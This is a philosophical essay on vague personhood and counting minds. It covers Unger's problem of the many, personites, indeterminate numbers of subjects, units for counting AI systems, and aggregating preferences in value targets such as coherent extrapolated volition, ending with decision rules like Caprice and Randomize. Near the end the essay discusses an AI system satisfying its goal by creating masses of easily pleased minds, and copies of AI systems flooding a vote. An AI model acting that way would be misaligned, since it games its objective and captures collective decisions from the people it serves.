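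Suppose that surgeons perform an operation from the middle of the Psychological Spectrum on a man who had begged them not to. The man who wakes likes his new character and wants to keep it. Reversing the operation would honour the earlier wish, but it would also force on the man who woke a change that he would not determinately survive.

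## Counting persons when their boundaries are vague

In 1980 Peter Unger argued that a chair with one healthy adult in it contains either a vast number of persons or none, whereas most people would say it contains exactly one. His argument is now known as the problem of the many.

Suppose Nora is sitting alone in her study and 20 of her skin cells are coming loose. None of the 20 is clearly still part of her, and none is clearly not. We can combine the rest of her body with any selection of these cells, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, slightly different collections. Some may be better candidates to be Nora than others, but many are exactly equal. For instance, 184,756 of the collections include exactly ten of the loose cells, so they hardly differ in size or mass. The argument then runs:

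1. Many collections of cells in the chair have an equal claim to be a person.
2. Each collection makes up an object, and different collections make up different objects.
3. If one of these objects is a person, they all are.
4. Therefore there are many persons in the chair, or there are none.

In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger insists that the problem of the many is not a sorites argument, because the candidates are all equally good and two are enough to raise it.

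A person's boundaries in time raise the same problem. Lewis (1999) points out in *Many, but almost one* that if a person comes into existence gradually, many candidates differ only in when they begin. In the 100-stage series, one candidate begins at stage 40, another at stage 50 and a third at stage 60. If supervaluationists are right about how "person" is vague, every human life contains several such overlapping candidates.

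Unger at first concluded that there are no persons in the chair, as he had in his sorites argument about removing cells. He later treated his own existence as undeniable, which leaves the alternative that there are many persons in the chair.

### Accepting the crowd

Someone who accepts that Nora's chair contains about a million people can explain why we don't notice them. We say "there's no beer" when we mean there is none in the house, and we may ignore Nora's near-duplicates in the same way. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* reports odd consequences that Hud Hudson has drawn from this view. When Nora raises her arm, all the others have to raise theirs, and we normally think that if two people can never act differently, at most one of them is acting freely.

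The view also has absurd results if each person counts for one. Suppose we can rescue either Nora, who now has 30 loose cells, or five strangers, who have 27 each. There are then 2³⁰ people (about 1.07 billion) in Nora's place and 5 × 2²⁷ (about 671 million) in the strangers' places, so we would have to save Nora just because she has more loose cells. To avoid this, a defender of the view has to stop counting persons and count something else, such as brains or experiences.

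Unger finds it easy to believe that he has billions of overlapping digestive systems, each digesting the same piece of chocolate, but incredible that billions of beings are each tasting it. He suggests that this favours substance dualism, on which a single nonphysical mind interacts with all the overlapping bodies. Dualism is a large commitment to take on to solve a puzzle about which skin cells belong to a body. The idea of a billion tasters seems incredible because their experiences would be separate, and it is not clear why bodies that share one brain would have separate experiences.

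Another response is to deny the second premise. Ned Markosian holds that some collections of things make up an object and others don't, and that nothing explains which. If so, perhaps only one of the collections in the chair makes up an object. Terence Horgan objects that such facts would be unconnected to everything else we know about the world.

### Exactly one person, but no particular one

Supervaluationists reject the third premise. On each precisification of "person", exactly one candidate in the chair is a person, so "There is exactly one person in the chair" is determinately true, although no candidate is determinately that person. Lewis compares this to owing someone a horse when there is no particular horse that you owe. Each precisification also makes the name "Nora" refer to the candidate it counts as a person, so "Nora is a person" is determinately true as well.

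The supervaluationist answer has the same structure as the claim that some stage of development is the first to be a person. That claim seemed hard to believe, but nearly everyone believes that there is one person in the chair. Robert Williams has defended the view that there are many persons in the chair largely because of this tension. Supervaluationists say that we resist the idea of a first stage because no stage is determinately the first. By the same reasoning, we should resist the idea of one person in the chair, but we don't. This weakens their explanation of why a first stage seems incredible, though it doesn't refute their answer to the problem of the many.

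Epistemicists say that exactly one candidate is Nora and nobody can find out which. People who think the world itself is vague can say that Nora is a vague object, different from all the precise collections. Lewis objects to this view with the example of Tibbles, a cat with 1,000 loose hairs. He argues that each precise collection has the size and shape of a cat and purrs when you stroke it, so a vague cat would only add one more candidate.

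All three answers rule out candidates that have the same working brain as Nora and differ from her by a flake of skin. If Nora has full moral claims and they have none, a few dead cells make an enormous moral difference. The natural reply is that the other candidates lose nothing, since whatever we do for Nora we also do for them.

### Counting by overlap

Lewis has a second answer, which allows that every candidate is a person. There is a range of cases between complete identity and complete separateness, although we usually think that two things are either identical or not. Conjoined twins who share only a finger are almost completely separate, while Nora's candidates are almost completely identical. In everyday counting, "there is one person in the chair" may mean that some person is in the chair and every person in the chair is almost identical to her. Lewis gives the example of a man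 who walks with difficulty and asks how many roads he has to cross. If two roads merge for a short stretch and he crosses there, the helpful answer is "one".

Counting by overlap gives the right result in the rescue case, because Nora's billion candidates count as one person and the strangers' candidates count as five. However, it works only when the candidates overlap almost completely. Lewis mentions a house with an attached garage that may or may not be part of it. The house with the garage and the house without it are not almost identical, yet the owner has one house. Lewis therefore combines counting by overlap with supervaluationism.

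Dan López de Sa proposes that we count only things that don't overlap at all. This gives one house, but it also makes the twins who share a finger one person. C. S. Sutton avoids this by ruling out only substantial overlap, judged by what the shared parts do rather than how much material they contain. A shared finger contributes little to either twin's mental life, so there are two twins. If the twins share part of a brain, this approach may give no definite number.

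### Large parts of persons

Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, gives a reason to think that at most one candidate is a person. Many ordinary words are *maximal*, meaning roughly that they don't apply to large parts of the things they apply to. For example, all of a house except one window is not a second house, though it would have been a house if the window had never existed.

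Sider applies this to consciousness in reply to an argument by Trenton Merricks. Mary has lost a finger. Martha is just like her but has all ten fingers, and "Martha-minus" is all of Martha except the finger Mary lacks. Mary and Martha-minus match atom for atom. Merricks claims that Mary is conscious and Martha-minus isn't, since otherwise thousands of conscious beings would be sitting where Martha is. He concludes that the arrangement of a thing's atoms doesn't determine whether it is conscious. Sider answers that whether a thing is conscious depends partly on what it is attached to, just as a lump isn't a rock if it is part of a larger rock. He calls a thing "conscious*" if it has everything else that consciousness requires, and he accepts that Martha-minus and many other beings where Martha is are conscious*.

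According to Sider, we use maximal words because they keep our counts manageable and let us refer to one thing at a time. These are good reasons to use a word that way, but they don't show that we may ignore a being in a state just like pain merely because it is attached to a finger. Sider's better point is that the conscious* beings share a brain and nearly everything else with Martha, so their experiences are not distinct from hers. If so, nobody can help Martha while harming them. But this may not hold for beings that share a brain today and have different futures.

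### Shorter-lived beings within a life

Lewis and many other philosophers think a person extends through time as a road extends through space. On this view, Nora's life has parts, such as the part from her thirtieth birthday to her fortieth. Mark Johnston calls these shorter-lived beings "personites", and Eric Olson calls them "subpeople". A personite that lasts ten years is just like a possible person who lives for only those ten years. If moral status depends on what a being is like in itself, personites seem to have the same status as persons.

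In one of Johnston's examples, someone studies Hungarian for months to prepare for a holiday in Hungary. This is normally fine, because the person who does the dull work also enjoys the trip. But a personite that ends the day before departure does the work and gets nothing in return. Similarly, a court that punishes someone for an old crime also punishes personites that didn't exist when the crime took place.

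Counting personites also distorts moral arithmetic. If we count only stretches of whole days, a life of *n* days contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 of them, including the whole life. That is about 107 million for a life of 40 years and 427 million for one of 80. If each stretch counted equally, a policy that gave two such people the same few minutes of benefit in the middle of their lives would do about four times as much good for the one with the longer life.

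Johnston concludes that there are no personites, and therefore that persons don't extend through time in this way. Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, argues that Johnston's objection succeeds if persons are long series of stages but fails if each person is a single stage. On the second view, Nora was once a child because an earlier stage suitably related to the present one was a child. *Self-Making and Subpeople* (2022) instead appeals to the idea that our beliefs about ourselves help determine where we begin and end. One could also say that "person" is maximal in time, which would exclude personites. But this again relies on a technicality, and here the excluded beings' interests can conflict with the person's.

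Others try to accommodate personites. *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* rejects "ethical singularity", the principle that each person's life contains only one being that matters morally, and argues that ordinary ethics does not need it. *Johnston versus Johnston* (2022) likewise argues that a plausible ethics is possible even if personites have the same status as persons.

The seriousness of the problem may depend on what can benefit a being. The personite that ends before the holiday has the same plans as the person, and it studies because it wants the trip to go well. The trip compensates it if it can benefit from getting what it wants after it has ceased to exist, but if only its own experiences can benefit it, nothing compensates it. The language student is therefore a harder case for people who base moral status on pleasure and pain than for those who base it on preferences.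 The punished personite is a hard case for both groups because it never chose the crime.

### Numbers of subjects that are not whole

In all these cases there is only one brain and, at any moment, apparently one stream of experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* that the number of streams need not be a determinate whole number either, so counting streams may not settle how many persons there are. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that someone has together. If Marcel tastes a cake, feels the warmth of his tea and remembers his childhood, all in one experience, there is one subject. If two of these experiences belong to one bundle and the third to another, there are two.

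The number of subjects might be *indeterminate*, meaning that nothing settles which of several numbers is correct, or *intermediate*, meaning that it has a definite value between two whole numbers. Suppose consciousness requires a global workspace, and there is no subject when the workspace has size 1,000 and exactly one when it has size 2,000. At size 1,500, it might be unsettled whether there are zero subjects or one, or there might be exactly half a subject if the number rises linearly with size. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue only that at least one of indeterminacy and intermediacy is possible. They find that philosophers resist fractions more than indeterminacy, and they admit that it isn't obvious what would make something 0.8 of a subject.

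Workspaces can also overlap. A system might have three processes in one group and four in another, with some information reaching all seven, some reaching only one group, and some reaching one process from each group. If nearly everything reaches all seven, the system looks like one slightly disunified subject. If almost nothing crosses between the groups, it looks like two subjects that communicate. Schwitzgebel and Nelson see no reason to expect a sharp line between these cases. They borrow a similar case from Luke Roelofs, in which someone joins two brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. If the number of subjects is always a determinate whole number, a single connection must turn two subjects into one.

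Partial connection occurs in actual cases. The Hogan twins are joined at the head and have overlapping brains. They can report each other's sensory experiences, though their personalities differ. An octopus's arms work partly independently of its head, so one might ask whether it contains one subject or nine. Neither example proves that the number of subjects is indeterminate, since better science might show that the twins have two streams of experience and the octopus has one. But it would be surprising if every possible pair of joined brains contained a definite number of subjects.

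One could try to restore whole numbers by counting overlapping bundles separately, since {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are two sets despite their overlap. Schwitzgebel and Nelson test this with two imaginary cases. In the first, two aliens have a million experiences each and share only the faint sound of a motor. In the second, a million experiences are shared and two are not, a green dot and a red dot, each of which is bundled with all the shared experiences but not with the other dot. Counting bundles gives two subjects in both cases. That seems right for the first but wrong for the second, which is almost exactly like a single subject.

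The main objection is that we can't imagine experiences that are neither quite together nor quite apart. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply, much as Schwitzgebel does about borderline consciousness, that we are trying to imagine within one unified experience something that by definition isn't unified. Integrated information theory always gives a whole number, but they think the boundaries it draws are implausibly sharp.

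Even if they are right, the number of persons may be more definite than the number of subjects. Suppose two conjoined twins feel each other's pain but have different friends, make different plans and disagree about what to do next. It might be unclear how many streams of experience they have, yet clear that they are two people, each with a claim to be consulted.

### What to count in an AI system

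In an earlier thought experiment, Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine an AI system in orbit that works with 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processor. If the system and the robots have enough of the right connections, together they are plausibly one subject. If they have few connections, there are plausibly 201 subjects, or 200 if the orbiting part isn't conscious. In between, the number may be indeterminate, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson warn against averaging 1 and 201 to get 101, since that would suggest something like 101 ordinary people.

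With today's chatbots, it is unclear even what kind of thing to count. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, report four candidates that David Chalmers distinguished that year:

- the model, which is defined by its weights, the numbers that training produces;
- a hardware instance, meaning a copy of the model running on particular machines;
- a thread, which consists of one conversation with its memory and context;
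- a virtual instance, which can continue from one conversation to the next.

Chalmers thinks the thing a user talks to is best understood as a virtual instance if a single model produces it, and as a thread if several models do.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts digital minds by role. A digital mind is defined as an AI system with several of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. The definition leaves open whether such a system feels anything. Shiller counts one mind for each system that fills a particular social or economic role and seems to act from a fairly coherent point of view, so if one model on one cluster of chips runs a hundred virtual friends, it counts as a hundred minds. On this basis, there could be hundreds of millions of digital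 minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude.

Shiller also scores systems for their "degree of mindedness". Each trait gets 1, 2 or 3 points, and the degree is the square of the total divided by 225, so a total of 10 gives 44 percent and a total of 7 gives 22 percent. These percentages are weights for comparing systems, not fractions of a subject. Even a system with the lowest score on every trait gets 11 percent.

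The choice of unit can change the count enormously. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one model, each copy provides 100 virtual friends, and each friend has had 50 separate conversations:

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Model | 1 |
| Hardware instance | 1,000 |
| Virtual friend | 100,000 |
| Conversation | 5,000,000 |

The figure of a hundred friends per copy follows Shiller's example, and the other numbers are invented. But they show that the choice of unit can matter as much as all the uncertainty in a forecast. We could avoid choosing a unit by measuring total computation, but we would then need to know how much computation makes a mind.

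The answers to Unger's problem don't help much here. A model and a single conversation are not almost identical, so we can't count them as one for everyday purposes. Supervaluationists could say that the number of persons is indeterminate between 1 and 5,000,000, but Lewis thinks their method is natural only when the possible meanings of a word don't differ too much. When they differ this much, as with the two meanings of "bank", speakers should say which they have in mind.

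The right unit may also depend on why we are counting. If one virtual friend aims to keep a secret and another aims to reveal it, it is odd to attribute both goals to a single preference-holder, and this favours counting friends rather than models. Whether each friend should have a vote is a further question. But suppose the company gradually lets its virtual friends share memories and plans, until they work like one agent with 100,000 screens. At some point it may become indeterminate how many preference-holders there are. Shiller's method would still give 100,000, because it counts from the users' side and each user would still have a friend.

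## Combining preferences when it is indeterminate who counts

Unlike an election, which has a register of voters, a goal such as "bring about what all persons want" comes with no list of whose wishes count. If it is indeterminate which beings are persons, or how many there are, it may also be indeterminate what the goal requires. This is a practical problem for value targets, descriptions of what designers want an AI system to bring about, because some of these targets refer to the wishes of a whole group.

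### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known target of this kind comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), which considers a future AI system far more capable than any human. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B, so in a sense he already wants box B. To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky proposed that the system do this for humankind as a whole and act where the resulting wishes agree.

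A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates what it means for wishes to agree. Nearly everyone would presumably object to being turned into paperclips, however much they learned, so the system should prevent that. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so the system should not interfere with that choice.

Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, settled preference among 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 percent, so the system would not follow a simple majority vote. He also suggested that it should be easier to block an action than to get one approved. He soon came to treat these rules as provisional. He also held that humankind might turn out to have no particular preference on some question, and that the system must not force an answer in that case.

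### Whose wishes go in

Yudkowsky would begin with the billions of humans now alive and let them decide later whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He includes infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease, but sees a problem with extrapolating each person's volition separately. A six-month-old may have nothing in mind that amounts to a wish to become an ordinary adult, so a system that used only the infant's own volition might develop the infant into something quite unlike a human being. He therefore prefers to extrapolate volition collectively, so that other people's wishes also affect what happens to the infant.

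Arbital offers three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, we might be wrong to think that their wishes should count. Second, their extrapolated wishes might be appalling, for instance if they wanted to rule over other animals that suffered. Third, people who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. Arbital admits that reasons like the first two would equally support leaving out everyone except the system's builders. The third depends on the political claim that "everyone alive" is an obvious group for rivals to settle on and includes everyone who might otherwise fight over the system, which animals and the dead will not do.

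But infants won't fight over it either, nor will tribes that have never heard of AI. Arbital includes them mainly because it seems worse to ignore powerless people who are alive than those who are dead, and because their relatives might take offence. A reader commenting on the page doubts that the group is an obvious choice. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a traditionalist might propose including every human who has ever lived.

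Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that designers can't avoid deciding whose wishes to include, and that including only those of existing humans is a bad choice. Moret compares it to a target that extrapolates only men's volitions. Such a target might treat women well if men, on reflection, cared enough about them, but nobody would think that an adequate safeguard. Moret proposes extrapolating the volitions of all sentient beings, including animals and any AI systems that can feel. A being qualifies if there is a non-negligible chance that it is sentient.

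Both groups have vague boundaries. "Existing humans" avoids the word "person", but it is unclear whether it covers a fetus at nineteen weeks, or a frozen patient whom doctors might one day revive. Moret's test works well when we are merely uncertain whether a being is sentient, as we may be about fish. It works less well for the robot with the damaged arm, if there is no fact about whether it feels anything. On Field's account of indeterminacy, someone who knew this would have zero confidence that the robot is sentient, so the robot would fail the test even though it isn't determinately nonsentient. Moret could instead include every being that is not determinately nonsentient. That would include the robot, but the new criterion also has borderline cases.

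### A close vote

Suppose a group must choose between X and Y by majority vote, and each person has one vote. Fifty clear persons want X, while 49 clear persons and two borderline persons want Y. One of the borderline persons is slightly more developed than the other, so a precisification of "person" may include neither, only the more developed one, or both.

| Borderline beings included | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Result |
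|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 49 | X wins |
| One | 50 | 50 | tie |
| Both | 50 | 51 | Y wins |

Epistemicists will say that one of these rows is correct but that nobody can know which. Supervaluationists will say that it is indeterminate what the group has chosen. Neither learning more about the two beings nor doing a recount would settle the matter.

Suppose that 60 clear persons want X, while 39 clear persons and two borderline persons want Y. X wins by 60 to 39, 40 or 41, depending on how many of the borderline persons count, so it wins on every precisification. The result is therefore determinate even though the number of voters is not. In general, a target defined over a vague group has determinate content when the result is the same on every acceptable way of drawing the group's boundary.

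Testing a result by including every borderline being on one side and none on the other can make it look less secure than it is. Suppose that, in the earlier vote of 50 to 49 for X, the more developed borderline being wants X and the less developed one wants Y. Including only the less developed one would produce a tie, but no acceptable precisification does this. The possible results are therefore 50 to 49, 51 to 49 and 51 to 50, and X wins in all of them.

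Coherent extrapolated volition avoids many close votes because it calls for action only where agreement is broad. If almost all of eight billion people object to something, a few million borderline humans can't change the result. Moret's sentient-beings version is more vulnerable to borderline cases. Snails and insects might be borderline, depending on which theory of consciousness is true, and they greatly outnumber the animals that clearly feel. Moret's version might therefore be less determinate than Yudkowsky's, even if it is fairer.

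A large majority is also less likely to settle the result when strength of preference counts. Suppose each of the 99 clear persons cares to degree 1, while each of the two borderline beings cares to degree 15. X has a total of 60. Y has 39 if we include neither borderline being, 54 if we include one and 69 if we include both, so the result is indeterminate again.

Some methods of bargaining give a small minority even more power. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with an objection to methods that use a lottery to make one member dictator if bargaining fails. If 1 percent of the members would use that power to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, the others will concede almost anything to avoid the lottery. The whole outcome could then depend on whether a few malicious borderline beings count as members.

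### Three rules that look alike

Someone might hope to remove the indeterminacy by stating the voting rule more carefully. An example that Robert Williams uses in *Indeterminate Oughts* shows what this can achieve. A bower bird loves blue things, and for the bird an outcome is exactly as valuable as the number of blue things in it. There are *N* blue things already. If the bird pecks to the right, it creates one more. If it pecks to the left, it creates two objects that are borderline blue. Here are three ways to state what the bird values:

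1. the number of things that are blue;
2. the number of things of which it is true that they are blue;
3. the sum of the degrees to which things are blue.

In classical logic, where every sentence is either true or false, these rules are equivalent. They differ when there are borderline cases. Under the first rule, it is indeterminate whether pecking left is worth *N* or *N* + 2, so it is indeterminate what the bird should do. Under the second, the answer depends on the theory of vagueness. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the two new objects add nothing, and the bird should peck right. A few philosophers hold that borderline claims are both true and false, in which case the objects add two and the bird should peck left. Under the third rule, two objects that are blue to degree 0.4 add 0.8, which is less than the 1 added by the clearly blue object on the right, so the bird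 should peck right. If they are blue to degree 0.6, they add 1.2, and the bird should peck left.

We can apply the same rules to the vote of 50 to 49 with two borderline beings who want Y:

| Rule | X | Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the persons | 50 | 49, 50 or 51 | indeterminate |
| Count those of whom it is true that they are persons, if borderline claims are neither true nor false | 50 | 49 | X wins |
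| The same, if borderline claims are both true and false | 50 | 51 | Y wins |
| Add up degrees of personhood, at 0.4 each | 50 | 49.8 | X wins |
| The same, at 0.6 each | 50 | 50.2 | Y wins |

So the vagueness of "person" need not make the target vague. Williams concludes that anyone who thinks it does must explain why the first rule is the right one. But the second and third rules give opposite results depending on the theory of truth or the exact degrees, and designers who write "what all persons want" have not chosen among the three rules. The choice matters morally, because if borderline claims are neither true nor false, the second rule denies a vote to every borderline person. That policy may be defensible, but it needs a moral defence.

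The second rule is also not fully precise. Williams notes that higher-order vagueness can bring the problem back, because it may be borderline whether it is true that some being is a person. The rule makes no difference for epistemicists, who keep classical logic.

### Letting the group decide who belongs

Yudkowsky's plan for chimpanzees suggests another solution. We could start with the clear persons and let them decide which borderline beings to admit. This should appeal to anyone who distrusts the designers' judgment, because the designers' first list need not be final. According to Arbital, if it is right to include animals, humans who had thought about it for long enough would decide to include them.

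Asking all the persons who counts as a person is circular, because we would already have to know whom to ask. Yudkowsky illustrates the general problem with the invented word "flongy". You can't ask which definition of it you would choose if you were flongier, because you would first need a definition to know what being flongier involves. You can instead start from some definition, see which one it leads you to choose, and repeat until the answer stops changing.

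A procedure with a fixed starting point avoids circularity, but its result can depend on where it starts. Suppose there are 100 clear persons and 30 borderline ones. Of the clear persons, 60 want to exclude the borderline beings and 40 want to include them, while all 30 borderline beings want to be included. If we start with only the clear persons, they vote 60 to 40 for exclusion, and every later vote will confirm it. If we start with all 130, they vote 70 to 60 for inclusion, and every later vote will confirm that. Since each group approves its own membership, its approval is no evidence that we started with the right group.

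Yudkowsky recognizes that different starting definitions might each lead to a self-endorsing outcome, and is content as long as the outcome is a good place to live. That may satisfy the 100, but it gives the excluded 30 no reason to accept the procedure. He also acknowledges that 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, so even someone who is clearly a person could be excluded.

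### Weighting votes by degree

The third rule gives every borderline being a fraction of a vote, which may seem a fair compromise. In the close vote, X wins if the two beings each have a weight below 0.5, and Y wins if they each have more. We don't always need to know the exact weight, because if every reasonable estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4, X wins determinately. In the vote of 60 to 39, each of the two would need a weight above 10.5 to change the result.

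Weights help more when the group can divide what it is choosing. Suppose a group splits a budget between two uses, X and Y, in proportion to the votes for each. Y gets 49.5 percent if neither borderline being counts and 50.5 percent if both count fully. At a weight of 0.4 it gets 49.9 percent, and at 0.6 it gets 50.1 percent. If only one option could win, the same change in weight would switch the winner from X to Y.

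But we still need a reason for the weights. A being that is a person to degree 0.4 need not get 0.4 of a vote, as with the borderline child's museum ticket. If the number represents moral status rather than degree of personhood, we need an argument that political influence should be proportional to moral status.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain why it is hard to derive suitable weights from the preferences themselves. Multiplying all the numbers that represent one being's preferences by ten leaves its choices unchanged, so choices alone don't show how strongly it wants something compared with other beings. John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, the best way to combine preferences is to add them up with weights, but his theorem doesn't specify the weights. Some methods give every being an equal say. Shulman and Bostrom object that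 a digital thermostat might then count as much as a human being. Weights based on bargaining power avoid this, but they come close to "might makes right" and neglect the vulnerable. Shelly Kagan's view that a being's interests count in proportion to its moral status would exclude the thermostat. It might also give some AI systems more weight than any human, since they could have more of the capacities on which Kagan bases status.

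### Votes for copies

Groups of humans change size slowly, but AI systems can copy themselves as fast as they can get hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) warns that a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

Suppose the group with a majority of 60 to 39 admits an AI system that wants Y, along with all its copies. Twenty-two copies are enough for Y to win. If the number of copies doubles every day, starting from one, there are 32 after five days. After 33 days there are about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people on Earth. Giving each copy a fractional vote hardly delays Y's win. If each vote has a weight of 0.4, the system needs 53 copies, which takes one more day.

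Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. An earlier forum discussion about computer emulations of human minds ("ems"), *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, similarly concludes that society must either restrict copying so that every instance can have a vote, or leave most copies without one.

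Alternatively, all the copies of one mind could share a single vote. This is reasonable while they are identical, and Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy may be another instance of the same person rather than a new one. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights collectively. But copies that do different jobs and make different friends will come to disagree. If they gain separate votes at some point, we face a sorites argument about when one voter became two, and anyone who wants more votes has a reason to make copies diverge. If they must always share one vote, a mind that began as a copy may have much less influence than an equally able mind that did not.

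Bostrom and Shulman think that how a mind came into existence should not affect its moral status. But they allow that society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, because people would otherwise have a strong incentive to make them. On this view, a being could have all the moral claims of a person without an equal vote. Even if we settled which AI systems are persons, and whether to count models, running copies or conversations, we would still have to decide how much influence each should have.

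Moret tries to prevent a related kind of manipulation by the AI system itself. A system whose goal was to satisfy all the beings that will exist after it acts could succeed by creating vast numbers of minds that are very easy to please. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. Under Moret's rule, the system must act on the wishes of the beings that exist at the time, and new minds join the group only once they exist. The current members would foresee the consequences of creating a billion easily pleased minds and would presumably decide against it.

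This works only if the current members control who creates new minds. A company that made a million copies of its AI system the day before Moret's target took effect would start with a million members that wanted whatever the company had designed them to want. Yudkowsky's choice of existing humans removes the incentive to make such copies, but an AI system that was clearly a person would then have no say of its own unless humans gave it one.

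## Choosing when a being's status is indeterminate

A group can sometimes put off deciding who its members are, but a decision about a particular being may be urgent. A hospital must either keep treating a patient or stop, and an AI system short of storage must either delete a program or keep it. If it is indeterminate whether the patient or the program is a person, nothing the decision-maker could learn would show which option is right. Philosophers have developed rules for such decisions mainly by studying the case of a selfish man who can provide for someone when it is indeterminate whether that person will be him.

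### The Cabinet

Peter van Inwagen imagined a machine called the Cabinet. Alpha goes in and Omega comes out, and the machine alters its occupant just enough to make it indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, as an operation from the middle of Parfit's Combined Spectrum might. Robert Williams adds a decision for Alpha, who cares only about what happens to himself. Alpha can pay a broker $100 now so that Omega will receive thousands, or he can spend the money on a party before he goes in.

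Williams counts Alpha's life up to that point as −100, any further years as +100, the riches as +100 and the party as +10. If Alpha isn't Omega, the years and the riches go to somebody else and count as 0.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

Suppose the machine works by chance, so that Alpha has a 50 percent chance of coming out unharmed and otherwise dies and is replaced. Investing is then worth 0 on average and refusing is worth −40, so he should invest. With these numbers, investing is better whenever his chance of survival is above 10 percent. The real Cabinet doesn't provide any such chance, because even if Alpha knows exactly what will happen to his cells and memories, it is indeterminate which column is correct, and he has no obvious way to weight the two.

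### Four policies

To compare the ways Alpha might respond, we can imagine that the broker makes the offer to many duplicates of him and varies the prize. There are four main possibilities:

- They always invest, however small the prize.
- They never invest, however large the prize.
- They invest whenever the prize exceeds some threshold.
- They choose inconstantly, so that some invest and others refuse even when the prize is the same.

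Williams argues for the fourth policy by eliminating the others, including the third, which probably seems the most sensible. He assumes that identity is what matters in survival, so a selfish person should care about Omega's welfare if and only if he is Omega. Williams also assumes that classical logic and semantics need no revision, so "Alpha is Omega" is either true or false even though it is indeterminate which.

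The first assumption counts against the two extreme policies because they treat an indeterminate question as settled, as they do in Vera's case. A threshold would make sense if Omega's welfare had partial weight for Alpha. Parfit's view of what matters could justify that partial weight, but the first assumption rules out his view. Williams thinks the best alternative is Lewis's account, on which it is partly true that Alpha survives, but the second assumption rules out that account.

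Epistemicists can accept both assumptions and still adopt a threshold, because they think Alpha simply doesn't know whether he will survive. The argument is therefore aimed at people who keep classical logic but deny that indeterminacy is ignorance, as many supervaluationists do. They may find it odd that duplicates who know and want the same things should act differently. If they find this odder than giving up one of the assumptions, they can treat it as a reason to reject one.

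### Caprice and Randomize

To show how inconstant choices could be rational, Williams starts from a rule that Brian Weatherson calls Caprice. This rule permits an act if and only if the act is best on at least one precisification. Investing is best on the precisifications where Alpha is Omega, and refusing is best on the others, so Caprice permits both.

Caprice allows an agent to choose differently each time but does not require it. A pessimist who always picks the act whose worst outcome is less bad would refuse to invest every time, since −90 is better than −100, without breaking the rule. Williams therefore adds a second rule, Randomize, which makes the chance of choosing an act equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best. If Alpha is Omega on 70 percent of them, he should have a 70 percent chance of investing.

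Randomize also fits some of what people do when they face a sorites series. Suppose an official has to classify 99 borderline versions of a program, starting with the one closest to being a clear person, and can draw the boundary in 100 equally acceptable places. If she were asked only about the 91st version, she would have a 9 percent chance of calling it a person. But if she has already called the first 90 persons, only ten boundaries are compatible with her verdicts, and nine of these also make the 91st a person, so her chance of calling it one is now 90 percent. This would explain why people feel pressure to keep giving the same answer. Williams concedes that the model doesn't explain why people who change their answer often revise their last few answers too.

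### Choices that come one after another

These rules run into trouble when one choice follows another. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, raised the problem for people whose confidence covers a range instead of having an exact value. Suppose your confidence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 10 to 80 percent, and you know that you will get two offers in quick succession:

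- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60 percent, and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40 percent. Your range of probabilities runs from below 40 percent to above 60 percent, so a permissive rule lets you refuse each bet. But taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Elga thinks that someone who cares only about money can't rationally refuse both, and concludes that a perfectly rational person's degrees of belief are always exact.

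Alpha can get into the same trouble. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers to return half his money if he cancels the contract. Cancelling is worth +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't, while keeping the contract is worth +100 or −100. Each is best on some precisification, so Caprice permits him to cancel. But if he invests and then cancels, he ends up with +5 or −95, when he could have had +10 or −90 by refusing to invest. If Alpha randomizes at even odds both times, he will invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

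Williams replies that a choice binds later ones. When Alpha invests, he rules out every precisification on which investing was not best, and he may then consider only the rest. He is Omega on all of these, so he may not cancel. The overall chances still match Randomize because the second choice uses the shares that remain after the first.

Elga had already criticized replies of this kind. If acting narrows your beliefs, then putting on a raincoat should make you more confident that it will rain, which is absurd. Elga also considers the reply that acting only commits you to a plan, and asks why the plan should matter. Someone who refused Bet A and someone who was never offered it face the same consequences when they consider Bet B. If they care only about those consequences, rationality should require the same of both.

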